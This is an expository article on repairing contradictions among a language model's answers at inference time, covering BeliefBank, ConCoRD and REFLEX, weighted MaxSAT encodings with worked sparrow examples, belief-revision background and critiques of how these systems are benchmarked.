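# Enforcing logical consistency across a language model's answers at inference time

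## Why a model's separate answers can contradict each other

Methods for enforcing logical consistency at inference time repair a language model's answers without changing the model. A model's answers to several related questions sometimes cannot all be true. The methods collect the answers, identify which ones imply or rule out others, and change some of them until they could all be true together.

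*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a repair method called ConCoRD, gives a small example. When asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, the question-answering model Macaw answers yes both times, but it answers no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. Any two of these answers are compatible. Sparrows could be birds without feet if some birds lacked feet, and if all birds had feet, sparrows could still lack them if they were not birds. Only the three answers together are contradictory, and logic alone cannot identify the wrong one, because changing any single answer would remove the contradiction.

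The contradiction can arise because the model answers each question separately. Mitchell and colleagues reproduce the case with three separate prompts, each containing one question and the options yes and no. The model computes a probability for each option using only its fixed weights and the text of that prompt. When it answers the question about sparrows' feet, it has no access to its earlier answer about birds, and no later step compares the three answers. Related answers often agree because they come from the same weights, but nothing enforces that agreement.

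Ordinary training doesn't enforce consistency between answers. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, point out that next-word training supervises one continuation at a time. It can teach a model that "alcohol" is a sensible ending for "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but it doesn't directly teach the model that the same word should become unlikely when "not" is removed. More labelled data may not help much. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, found that a classifier trained on 1% of the labels, with an added penalty for inconsistency, was much more consistent than ordinary classifiers trained on all of them.

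Macaw dates from 2021, but newer models still have the problem to varying degrees. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four logical or grammatical rewordings. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. GPT-5.4 had the same base accuracy and got all five right in 86.6% of families; o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, did so in 96.9%. A family with five matching wrong answers also fails this test, even though the answers don't contradict each other. Such families can account for at most 1.1 percentage points of GPT-5.4-mini's failures, because it got only 1.1% of the base questions wrong. In at least 38.6% of families, it answered the base question correctly but got at least one rewording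 wrong.

Consistency varies widely with the kind of question. GPT-5.4 was fully consistent on multi-hop inference, the category closest to the sparrow case, but only 50% consistent on nested negations. Setting its reasoning effort to high raised consistency on nested negations to 94% but lowered it on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, because the model began to answer "Cannot be determined" where a definite answer logically followed.

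Random sampling explains little of this inconsistency. Gu and Chen set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness, on every model that allows it. Repeated answers to the same question also tend to agree. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put each of 270 prompts to five current models ten times, and between 89.6% and 97.4% of prompts drew consistent answers, depending on the model. Staying consistent across different questions is harder. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models how pairs of items relate in time, in space and in a family tree, then estimated the share of answers that would have to change to make the whole set consistent. No model was fully consistent on every test. Even o4-mini, which did well on rewordings, scored 14.74% inconsistency on two of the three sets of dates.

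*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested nine models on invalid steps from proofs they had written, asking each model separately whether its own step followed. Every model rejected every such step, 58 of them for GPT-5.2 and 91 for Claude Opus 4.5. These were elementary errors, so the result may not carry over to hard ones. Still, the same weights could produce the right verdict in another pass, and repair by comparing answers depends on that.

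### Beliefs and the relations between them

In this literature, a belief is a statement, the true or false value the model gives it when asked, and a confidence. Using the word implies nothing about inner states. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) represents a belief as a triple, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that comes from the model's own output, and it need not be a good estimate of how often the model is right. A statement labeled false counts as a belief in its negation, so a "no" to "Is a poodle a bird?" counts as the belief "a poodle is not a bird".

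A relation is a logical link between statements. What it does, in practice, is rule out some combination of truth values.

| Relation | Example | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "A poodle is a dog" entails "a poodle is an animal" | First true, second false |
| Equivalence | "An eagle is a bird" and "an eagle is a type of bird" | One true, the other false |
| Contradiction | "Oxygen is colourless" and "oxygen is blue" | Both true |
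| Mutual exclusion | Nothing is both a bird and a fish | Both true of the same thing |

Contradiction and mutual exclusion both rule out two statements being true together. Contradiction holds between two particular sentences, while mutual exclusion is a general rule about categories that yields a contradiction for every animal. Kassner and colleagues write the exclusion as two rules, "if X is a bird, X is not a fish" and "if X is a fish, X is not a bird." The statements "X is a bird" and "X is a fish" can still both be false, as they are for a poodle, whereas exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true.

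Kassner and colleagues gathered these relations beforehand, partly by hand. Mitchell and colleagues instead estimate them with an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. It takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The order of the sentences matters because entailment can hold in only one direction. "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is travelling to Berlin", but the second doesn't entail the first, since John might be driving. To show that two sentences are equivalent, the model must therefore be run in both directions and predict entailment each time.

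If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but entailment models often label the pair differently when the order changes. Li and colleagues tested entailment models based on BERT, an earlier language model, by swapping the sentences in pairs the models had labelled contradictions. The models gave a different label about 60% of the time. An entailment model is a neural network that processes one pair per pass, so its labels can be inconsistent for the same reason that Macaw's answers are.

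### Measuring consistency and accuracy

The usual measure of consistency starts from a list of if-then rules that the dataset's builders treat as correct. Li and colleagues introduced the underlying quantity, τ (tau), and Kassner and colleagues adapted it to beliefs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of rules whose condition is believed but whose conclusion is not}}{\text{number of rules whose condition is believed}}$$

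*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the systems BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX all measure consistency as 1 − τ.

Suppose a model answers yes when asked separately whether a sparrow is a bird, is an animal, is a living thing and has gills. It answers no when asked whether a sparrow has feet and whether it is a fish. These answers satisfy or violate five rules as follows.

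| Rule | Condition believed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bird → has feet | Yes | Broken |
| Bird → animal | Yes | Kept |
| Bird → not a fish | Yes | Kept |
| Animal → living thing | Yes | Kept |
| Fish → has gills | No | Not counted |

Four rules apply and the model breaks one, so τ is 1/4 and consistency is 0.75. The false belief in gills doesn't lower the score, because none of the rules that apply contradicts it.

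Either of two easy changes would raise consistency here to a perfect 1.0. Changing "a sparrow has feet" to yes is a good flip, meaning one that corrects an error. Changing "a sparrow is a bird" to no is a bad flip, because it creates an error, but it removes the first three rules from the count and leaves only one rule, which is kept. A system that answers no to everything makes no condition on this list true, so it breaks no rule and its consistency fraction is zero over zero.

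Li and colleagues chose the conditional form with part of this in mind. Dividing by all the rules lets a model lower its violation rate simply by not affirming their conditions. Dividing by only the applicable rules removes the credit for rules that don't apply, so a model that answers by coin flip scores about 0.5 rather than 0.75. A model can still improve its score by denying the condition of a rule it would otherwise break.

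Richardson and colleagues address a related problem, which is that a model can satisfy a constraint by chance. An implication between two statements holds in three of their four true-false combinations, and the sparrow pattern, with three statements, holds in seven of eight. Their measure subtracts this chance level and rescales, so that 0 means chance and 1 means full satisfaction. A model that gives every statement a probability of zero would still score 1 on implications, because an implication with a false condition is true. It would score −1 on a constraint that requires exactly one of two statements to hold, so constraints of that form can detect a model that denies everything. A statement and its negation form such a constraint, and none of twelve open models of up to 14 billion parameters beat chance on more than 23.1% of these pairs. These were base models without chat training,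 so the result is weak evidence about commercial assistants.

Consistency should be measured together with correctness, because a model can be consistent and still wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that describes, without contradicting itself, a world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of correctness when most of the correct answers are "no", as in the BeliefBank data. If 20 of 100 statements are true, a system that denies all 100 is 80% accurate.

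F1 avoids this by looking only at the yes side. Precision is the share of the system's yes answers that are correct, recall is the share of the true statements that it answers with yes, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The system that denies everything finds none of the 20 true statements, so its F1 is zero. Kassner and colleagues report a precision of about 54% and a recall of about 98% for Macaw's raw answers, which gives an F1 of roughly 70%. The model accepted nearly every true statement but also many false ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. A repair step can improve answers like these a lot by changing yes to no, but its gains may differ on a model that more often wrongly rejects true statements.

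### From answers to a repaired set

The systems differ in almost every component, but most of them follow roughly the same route. With the sparrow questions it runs like this:

1. Collect the answers. The base model, whose weights stay frozen, answers each question separately, and the system records a confidence with each answer. Suppose it is 0.95 for "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.6 for the "no" on feet.
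2. State them as sentences. Entailment models expect statements, so ConCoRD uses a small language model to turn a question and its answer into one, as in "a poodle is not a river".
3. Find the relations. A written rule may already link being a bird to having feet, or an entailment model may judge that "a sparrow is a bird" entails "a sparrow has feet". Either way the second of Macaw's three answers disappears into the relation, and a three-way clash becomes a clash between two statements.
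4. Weigh them. Each relation becomes a constraint, a condition on truth values. A hard constraint may never be broken; a soft one costs a penalty, say 0.9 here. Changing one of the model's answers has a price too, which depends on its confidence.
5. Solve. A program, usually a weighted satisfiability solver, looks for the truth values with the lowest total cost. If prices simply equal confidences, changing the answer on feet costs 0.6, giving up the bird costs 0.95 and ignoring the relation costs 0.9, so the answer on feet changes.
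6. Return the revised answers. The sparrow now has feet, and the base model is exactly as it was.

With the two confidences exchanged, the same procedure would conclude that a sparrow is not a bird.

Self-consistency decoding samples several answers to one question and keeps the most frequent, so it can settle on the answer that sparrows have no feet without checking what the model says about birds. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists it among the advances that have not fixed contradictions between answers. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) uses retraining, which changes the model's weights so that its raw answers are more consistent with each other, whereas enforcement at inference time works only on the answers.

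## Choosing the cheapest set of changes with a satisfiability solver

Once a system has its answers and the relations between them, deciding which answers to change is a weighted maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem. The task is to label each statement true or false so that the total weight of the broken constraints is as small as possible.

### Clauses and their weights

A variable stands for one statement and is either true or false. Let *b* stand for "a sparrow is a bird" and *f* for "a sparrow has feet". A literal is a variable or its negation, such as *b* or ¬*b* ("not *b*"). A clause joins literals with "or", written ∨. An assignment sets every variable to true or false, and it satisfies a clause if at least one of the clause's literals is then true.

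MaxSAT solvers usually take a list of clauses as input, so each relation has to be converted into one or more clauses. The rule "If a sparrow is a bird, it has feet" fails only when *b* is true and *f* is false. The clause ¬*b* ∨ *f* fails in exactly the same case, so it can replace the rule. Other relations can be converted the same way, using one clause for each combination of truth values that the relation rules out. Each clause fails only for its own combination.

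| Relation | Clauses |
|---|---|
| *p* entails *q* | ¬*p* ∨ *q* |
| *p* and *q* together entail *r* | ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q* ∨ *r* |
| *p* and *q* are equivalent | ¬*p* ∨ *q*; *p* ∨ ¬*q* |
| *p* and *q* exclude each other | ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q* |
| Exactly one of *p* and *q* is true | *p* ∨ *q*; ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q* |

The clause for an entailment works in both directions, so "a sparrow is a bird" counts as evidence that a sparrow has feet, and "a sparrow has no feet" counts as evidence that it is not a bird. The rules "a bird is not a fish" and "a fish is not a bird" become the same clause when converted, and a program that includes both copies penalizes one contradiction twice. Mitchell and colleagues remove duplicates from ConCoRD's inferred constraints, keeping only the copy with the highest weight.

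Ordinary satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies every clause. When the answers contradict each other, none does, so weighted MaxSAT gives each clause a weight and minimizes the total weight of the violated clauses. A hard clause in effect has infinite weight, but in practice a large finite weight can be used instead. Sang, Beame and Kautz (2007), in *A Dynamic Approach to MPE and Weighted MAX-SAT*, use a weight at least as large as the sum of all the soft weights, so that no gain on the soft clauses can outweigh violating a hard one.

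The model's answers become clauses too. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues turn the belief that a poodle is a dog, with confidence 0.9, into a one-literal clause with weight 0.9. A "no" becomes a negated literal. Without these clauses, the solver could satisfy the rules by changing any answer without penalty. BeliefBank passes the answers and the rules to Z3, a general-purpose solver, which returns a truth value for every sentence.

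A hard clause with a single literal fixes a statement's truth value. In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) suggest one-literal clauses, either weighted or hard, as a simple way to give observed data priority over other propositions. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues add a sentence from a reference document to the model's answers and require it to be true.

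### The sparrow example in numbers

The solver receives three clauses, with the same confidences as before for the first two: *b* (the bird) with weight 0.95, ¬*f* (the "no" on feet) with weight 0.60, and the rule linking them, ¬*b* ∨ *f*, with weight 0.80. The two variables allow four assignments. The last column shows what happens if the rule's weight drops to 0.50.

| Bird? | Feet? | What the assignment breaks | Cost, rule at 0.80 | Cost, rule at 0.50 |
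|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The rule | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Yes | Yes | The "no" on feet | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No | No | The "yes" on bird | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No | Yes | Both answers | 1.55 | 1.55 |

With the rule at 0.80, the option with the lowest penalty is to accept that sparrows have feet. With the rule at 0.50, breaking it carries a smaller penalty than changing either answer, so the solver leaves the contradiction in place, which is still the correct solution to the problem it was given. A soft rule changes an answer only if its weight exceeds the smallest penalty for a change that would satisfy it, which here is 0.60. If the rule were hard, the first row would be unavailable and the solver would choose the second.

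Because penalties add up, several weak answers can outweigh a strong one. Suppose the model also answers, with confidence 0.40, that a sparrow doesn't have wings, and a second rule of weight 0.80 links being a bird to having wings. Keeping the answer that a sparrow is a bird and satisfying both rules means reversing both of the other answers, for a penalty of 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00. Reversing the bird answer instead also satisfies both rules, for a penalty of 0.95. In the lowest-penalty solution, a sparrow is therefore not a bird and has neither feet nor wings. Two of the model's three answers were wrong before the repair, and all three are wrong after it. ConCoRD includes a correction aimed at this pattern.

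### From multiplied probabilities to added weights

The example adds confidences, but multiplying them is more natural if they are probabilities. ConCoRD and REFLEX both start from a factor graph, which represents the score of an assignment as a product of terms, each depending on a few statements.

In the sparrow example, the model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.95. It denies that a sparrow has feet with a probability of 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for "a sparrow has feet". As with ConCoRD's relations, the rule contributes a factor of 1 when it holds and 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 when it fails. The model's contradictory answers score 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.114, while answering that a sparrow is a bird and has feet scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The assignment with the highest product is called the most probable explanation, or MPE.

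A MaxSAT solver adds weights, so the product has to become a sum. Logarithms do this, and because the logarithm is an increasing function, the same assignment stays on top. Sang and colleagues give the derivation for the probabilities of individual variables. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of statement *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the assignment makes it true and 0 if not. Then

$$\prod_{x_i=1} p_i \prod_{x_i=0} (1-p_i) \;=\; \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{x_i} \prod_i (1-p_i)$$

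The last product is the same for every assignment, so it can't affect the choice. The logarithm of the rest is

$$\sum_i x_i \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Making statement *i* true therefore adds its log-odds to the sum. If the statement's probability is above one half, the log-odds are positive and become the weight of the clause *x*ᵢ. If the probability is below one half, the log-odds are negative, and their absolute value becomes the weight of the clause ¬*x*ᵢ.

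Relations convert in the same way. A factor that equals 1 when a clause holds and *r* when it fails becomes that clause with weight −log *r*. If *r* is zero, the weight is infinite and the clause is hard. A factor with a more complicated pattern of values needs several clauses, one for each combination of truth values that it penalises. We can rewrite every factor over true-or-false statements like this, so the most probable assignment of the factor graph is also the MaxSAT solution whose violated clauses have the lowest total weight. *Using Weighted MAX-SAT Engines to Solve MPE* (Park, 2002) presented a simple reduction from MPE to weighted MaxSAT. It reported that approximate MaxSAT methods often produced far better solutions than earlier local search methods designed for MPE.

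With natural logarithms, the sparrow example becomes:

| Assignment | Product, rule at 0.80 | Cost, rule at 0.80 | Cost, rule at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, no feet | 0.114 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Bird, feet | 0.380 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Not a bird, no feet | 0.030 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Not a bird, feet | 0.020 | 3.35 | 3.35 |

With the rule at 0.80, both methods conclude that the sparrow has feet. At 0.50, adding the raw confidences leaves the contradiction in place, but the logarithmic weights remove it. The logarithmic weights change the "no" on feet to "yes" once the rule's confidence exceeds one third. Raising a confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 barely changes a raw weight but doubles a log-odds weight, from 4.6 to 9.2. The same confidence can therefore have quite different effects in two systems that both use MaxSAT.

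REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), uses confidences directly as penalties in a factor graph. After rescaling the model's raw scores, it sets the penalty for going against an answer or rule equal to its confidence. An assignment's score is the product of exp(−penalty) over the answers and rules it goes against. The logarithm of this score is minus the total penalty, so the most probable assignment is the one with the lowest total penalty. The probabilities in the graph needn't match the model's own. A statement with a confidence of 0.95 and no relations to others has a probability of only about 0.72 in the graph, because the odds in its favour are e^0.95, or about 2.6 to 1.

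The REFLEX paper also describes its goal as finding the assignment with "minimum overall weight", which contradicts its formulas. A weight is exp(−cost), so the lowest-cost assignment has the *maximum* weight. In the first sparrow table, costs of 0.60 and 1.55 correspond to weights of 0.55 and 0.21, so minimising the weight would select the worst of the four assignments. This looks like a slip in wording, since the same sentence goes on to give the correct objective, minimising the sum of costs.

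### How hard the search is

Each additional statement doubles the number of assignments. REFLEX's graphs average more than 350 nodes per question, and 350 true-or-false statements would allow about 10¹⁰⁵ assignments. Weighted MaxSAT and MPE are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

That applies only to the worst case, and solvers can often skip most of the search. A branch-and-bound solver keeps the cost of the best assignment found so far and abandons any partial assignment that already costs more. In the first sparrow table, once it has found the solution at 0.60, it can ignore both assignments in which the sparrow isn't a bird, because that choice alone costs 0.95. If no clause links one group of statements to another, a solver can solve each group separately.

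Core-guided solvers, including the RC2 solver that ConCoRD uses, first try to satisfy every clause. If they can't, they extract an unsatisfiable core, a subset of clauses that can't all hold together. The three sparrow clauses form such a core. Any assignment must break at least one of them, so the total weight of the broken clauses can't be lower than the smallest weight, 0.60. The solver relaxes the core by that amount and tries again. Here it finds an assignment whose broken clauses weigh exactly 0.60 in total, which must be optimal. Local search starts with a full assignment and tries successive changes to it. Sang and colleagues note that it is faster on most MaxSAT problems and scales better, but doesn't prove that its solution is optimal.

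ConCoRD's solver is fast. Mitchell and colleagues report average solve times per question of under 4 milliseconds for yes/no questions about animals and plants, under 1 millisecond for questions about images, and under 20 milliseconds for open factual questions. On the factual questions, solving took less than a tenth of the time of one pass through the neural networks. The yes/no test has 12,636 facts about 85 entities, or about 149 per entity, and ConCoRD solves each entity's questions as one batch. At under 4 milliseconds per question, an average batch takes less than 0.6 seconds, even though it has 2¹⁴⁹ possible assignments. Mitchell and colleagues found only one batch in the yes/no and image tasks that the solver couldn't handle efficiently, and they set time limits of 30 seconds for the yes/no task and 10 seconds for the image task.

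A solver can only enforce the clauses it receives. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) shows that checking statements in pairs can't certify that a whole set is consistent. For example, any two of Macaw's three original answers are compatible, but all three together are not. The single clause ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q* ∨ *r* would capture this conflict, but a system that compares only two sentences at a time may never generate it.

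### Earlier work on repairing beliefs

Researchers worked on repairing inconsistent beliefs well before language models existed. Truth maintenance systems, such as the one de Kleer described in 1986, recorded which assumptions each conclusion depended on and which combinations of assumptions led to contradictions. A program could then withdraw an assumption along with everything that depended on it.

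Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), drawing on philosophy and logic, set out conditions for rational belief revision, known by their initials as AGM. A revision must include the new information, keep the beliefs consistent where possible and discard no more of them than necessary. *LogicVault*, a 2026 framework that stores a model's answers in symbolic form, bases its belief updates on AGM.

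AGM doesn't fix a single measure of how much a revision gives up. Dalal's method, from 1988, counts changed truth values (the Hamming distance). *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision* (2016) describes the method as keeping the assignments that fit the new information and are closest to the old beliefs. Suppose the old beliefs are that a sparrow is a bird and has no feet, and the new information is that birds have feet. Accepting that the sparrow has feet changes one truth value, and so does denying that it is a bird, so Dalal's method keeps both possibilities open. Weighted MaxSAT with a hard rule and equal weights on the answers produces the same tie. Confidences of 0.95 in the bird answer and 0.60 in the no-feet answer break the tie in favour of the sparrow having feet.

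Roth and Yih (2004) used a similar method in language processing. Separate classifiers scored possible labels for the people, places and relations in a sentence. An integer linear program, which optimises a sum subject to linear constraints on whole numbers, then chose the highest-scoring consistent combination of labels. For instance, the constraints allowed only a person to "live in" a place.

Probabilistic soft logic instead lets truth values range from 0 to 1. With *b* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.40, the rule "*b* implies *f*" falls short by 0.55, and the method adjusts the values to reduce the weighted total of such shortfalls. Using continuous values makes the optimisation much easier than MaxSAT, but the resulting degrees of truth must still be converted to yes or no. Pujara and colleagues applied the method in 2013 to knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts, that programs had extracted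 from noisy data. Kassner and colleagues say BeliefBank's reasoning component applies similar ideas to a language model's predictions.

### Certificates and the price of coherence

*Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* (2026) combines belief revision with MaxSAT. A language model supplies candidate answers with preference scores, and the system selects the set with the highest total score that satisfies every logical condition. Because these conditions are hard constraints, the system can't leave a contradiction in place the way the soft rule with weight 0.50 did.

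The system also issues certificates that let an independent program check its work. The program can easily check that the answers satisfy the conditions by substituting the truth values into the clauses. A certificate of optimality, which the paper makes optional, has to rule out every better solution. *Certified Core-Guided MaxSAT Solving* shows how a solver can provide one by logging its deductions as a proof for a separate checker, and reports that this is viable in practice for state-of-the-art core-guided solvers. Both certificates would still be valid if the rule about birds and feet were false or the system had translated an answer wrongly, because neither covers the step before solving. The benchmarks that the certified-coherence paper proposes avoid the translation problem by using symbolic problems and controlled language with an unambiguous logical meaning.

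The paper proposes two measures of how much a repair changes. The coherence gap is the log-preference lost by satisfying all the conditions. In the sparrow example, with probabilities as preferences, the model's own answers score 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and the best coherent answers score 0.38, so the gap is ln(0.57/0.38), or about 0.41. The repair distance is the size of the smallest change that restores consistency, which is 1 here if it counts changed answers. The two measures can rank repairs differently. Reversing one answer with a probability of 0.99 gives a gap of 4.6, while reversing three answers with a probability of 0.60 gives a gap of 1.2. A large gap shows that the repair overrode confident answers, but it can't show whether the model or a rule was wrong.

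According to the paper, its selection problem is equivalent to distance-based belief revision, with a version of Dalal's method as a special case, and remains NP-hard even under severe restrictions. A probabilistic extension keeps a distribution over coherent sets of answers instead of returning only one set. It looks for the coherent distribution closest to the model's own by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The usual form of this projection removes the contradictory assignments and rescales the rest to sum to 1. For the sparrow, the remaining scores of 0.38, 0.03 and 0.02 become about 88%, 7% and 5%. The probability that a sparrow has feet rises from 40% to 93%, and the probability that it is a bird falls from 95% to 88%. A MaxSAT solver would return only the first assignment, a bird with feet, and discard the other two, which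 together have a 12% probability.

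## Storing answers and checking them against written rules

A solver needs a set of answers and a set of rules. BeliefBank takes the answers from a memory that grows as the model answers questions, and the rules from a list that people prepared beforehand. Kassner and colleagues knew of no earlier system that combined a language model with a constraint solver in this way.

### A memory that the solver revises

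The system receives a stream of sentences, such as "a poodle is a dog", and asks the base model whether each one is true. The base model is Macaw, which Tafjord and Clark (2021) built on an earlier language model, T5, and described in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*. The largest version of Macaw has 11 billion parameters, but BeliefBank uses one with 770 million. Macaw labels each sentence "yes" or "no", and the system stores the sentence, the label and its confidence as a triple.

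Each rule links two sentences that contain a variable, X. For example, if "X is a dog" is true, then "X has a tail" should be true, with a penalty of, say, 0.8 for breaking the rule. Replacing X with "a poodle" turns the rule into a constraint on two sentences that the memory may contain.

The questions arrive in ten batches. After each batch, the system runs the Z3 solver over every answer so far and updates the memory wherever the solver's truth value differs from the stored one. A new answer can therefore lead the solver to change an old one. Each run starts from the model's raw answers, so the solver can also undo a change it made earlier.

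In the BeliefBank paper, Macaw classed a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate, which exclude each other, so one of the answers must be denied. To illustrate the repair with invented numbers and an invented order of questions, suppose the confidences are 0.70 for the vertebrate and 0.65 for the plant, and every rule has weight 0.80. The solver looks for the smallest penalty, which is the total weight of the answers it denies and the rules it breaks. With only these two answers in memory, it denies that a pine is a plant. Then a later batch adds the answer that a pine is a tree, with confidence 0.80, and a rule that trees are plants. Denying the plant now also requires denying the tree or breaking that rule, for a total penalty of 1.45, while the penalty for denying the vertebrate is still 0.70. The solver therefore restores the plant and denies the vertebrate. Kassner and colleagues explain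 the actual repair the same way, saying that denying "a pine is a plant" would have broken many other rules.

BeliefBank has a second mechanism, which shows the model some of its stored answers along with a new question. The results below are for the solver alone.

### Where the rules came from

Kassner and colleagues chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. Each concept occurs there more than 100 times, and they left out plurals, obscure terms and clearly ambiguous words such as "bat". For each concept, they collected the facts about what it is, what it has, what it is made of, what it is part of, what properties it has and what it can do. They used a template to turn each fact into a rule, so (dog, HasA, tail) became "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They then removed the false rules by hand, which left 1,836.

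The mutual exclusions came from the category trees in ConceptNet and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Kassner and colleagues assumed that two categories directly under the same parent exclude each other, as dogs and birds do. They call this an approximation, and it would fail in a tree that listed "pet" beside "mammal". The assumption gave 388 pairs, each written as two rules, which brought the total to 2,612 constraints.

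That total excludes a third group, the backward rules. For every property, these list all the categories that have it, as in "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or ...". They have a lower weight because the list may be incomplete. Kassner and colleagues added them to discourage the trivial solution in which every sentence is false.

Without backward rules, the solver can deny a category too easily. Suppose the model answers that a poodle is a dog (0.60), has a tail (0.90) and has no fur (0.70), and that two forward rules of weight 0.80 link being a dog to having a tail and having fur. The repair with the lowest penalty, 0.60, is to deny that the poodle is a dog. Suppose there is also a backward rule of weight 0.30 for tails, and the model has firmly denied that the poodle is any other animal with a tail. Denying that it is a dog now carries a penalty of 0.90, so the solver instead accepts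 that the poodle has fur, for a penalty of 0.70.

The backward rules alone don't exclude the trivial solution in which every sentence is false, because then nothing has a tail and the backward rule still holds. The main obstacle to that solution is the penalty for reversing all the model's "yes" answers. The backward rules add to the penalty for a more likely mistake, which is to deny the category but keep its properties. They can also cause mistakes. In one case, several weak rules together led the system to conclude that a rat was a cat.

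The example weights above vary from rule to rule, but the experiment used only two values, one for forward rules and exclusions and another for backward rules. Kassner and colleagues chose the pair that gave the highest F1 on a calibration set of 1,072 labelled facts about seven entities. They describe the system as working without training data, and the model is indeed not trained, but the enforcement step depends on these labels.

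### An answer key derived from the same rules

The test covers 85 animals and plants. For each one, Kassner and colleagues substituted its name for X throughout the rules and found the sentences that no forward rule implies. They labelled these by hand, then used the implications and exclusions to work out labels for other sentences. For example, if a poodle is labelled as a dog, it follows from the rules that it has a tail and is not a bird. This produced 12,525 labelled facts, about 147 per entity. They call the labels "silver" rather than gold because the implications have exceptions.

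Later papers count the released data differently. Mitchell and colleagues report 12,636 facts and 4,060 constraints, while *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* reports 2,224 constraints. Counting each exclusion once gives the lower constraint count. Adding one backward rule for each of the 1,836 implications gives 4,060, which probably explains the higher count, although Mitchell and colleagues don't break their figure down.

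The test favours the solver because the solver enforces the same rules that produced the labels. Suppose one rule is that birds can fly. The labelling procedure then marks "penguins can fly" as true. If Macaw correctly answers that they can't, the solver may change the answer to match the rule. The test counts this as a good flip, although an independent answer key would count it as a bad one. The paper doesn't report how many labels are wrong in this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

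Even when every label is correct, the test's design makes the solver's task easier than it would be elsewhere. The answer key largely obeys the enforced rules, so the solver seldom has to change a correct answer to make the set consistent. Every sentence in the test also appears in at least one rule. Many ordinary questions would not be covered by any rule, and the solver could not correct the answers to those.

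The test is still informative, because the solver doesn't see the hand labels and most of the many consistent sets of answers for each entity are wrong. The solver finds a good set only if the model's answers point towards it. The shared source also doesn't guarantee the written rules the best score. Mitchell and colleagues later obtained a higher F1 on this dataset with relations from an entailment model.

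### What the solver changed

Without any feedback to the model, the solver raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 and consistency from 72.5 to 96.0 by the end of the tenth batch. The two measures improved at very different speeds:

| Share of questions asked | F1, raw | F1, with solver | Consistency, raw | Consistency, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 98.2 |
| 30% | 70.0 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 96.5 |
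| 50% | 69.3 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 96.3 |
| 70% | 69.2 | 82.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 |
| 100% | 69.3 | 85.8 | 72.5 | 96.0 |

After the first batch, consistency was already 25 points higher than in the raw answers, but F1 had risen by only 3. The memory then held about 15 sentences per entity, so a contradiction between two of them was easy to remove, but there was little other evidence to indicate which one was wrong. Later batches added that evidence, as the tree did in the pine example. Consistency fell slightly over those batches, which is possible because the rules are soft.

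Macaw's errors suited this kind of repair because nearly all of them were false statements it accepted as true. Its recall was about 98% and its precision about 54%, so for every 100 true statements, it rejected about 2 and also accepted about 83 false ones.

This makes it easier to find the wrong answer in a contradiction. When two "yes" answers exclude each other, at least one is wrong. When an answer breaks an implication, either the "yes" to the condition or the "no" to the conclusion is wrong. Wrong "no" answers, such as Macaw's "no" when asked whether sparrows have feet, were rare, so the correct repair is nearly always to withdraw a "yes". True statements about the same entity also tend to support one another, while a stray false one clashes with them.

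Kassner and colleagues don't give precision and recall after the repair. If recall stayed at 98%, an F1 of 85.8 would require a precision of about 76%, which means removing roughly 53 of the 83 wrong "yes" answers. The experiment also doesn't compare the repair with a simple alternative, accepting a "yes" only above a confidence threshold chosen on the calibration set. Such a threshold would also turn some wrong "yes" answers into "no", without any rules, but it's hard to tell how much of the 16.5-point gain it would match.

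### Corrections by a person

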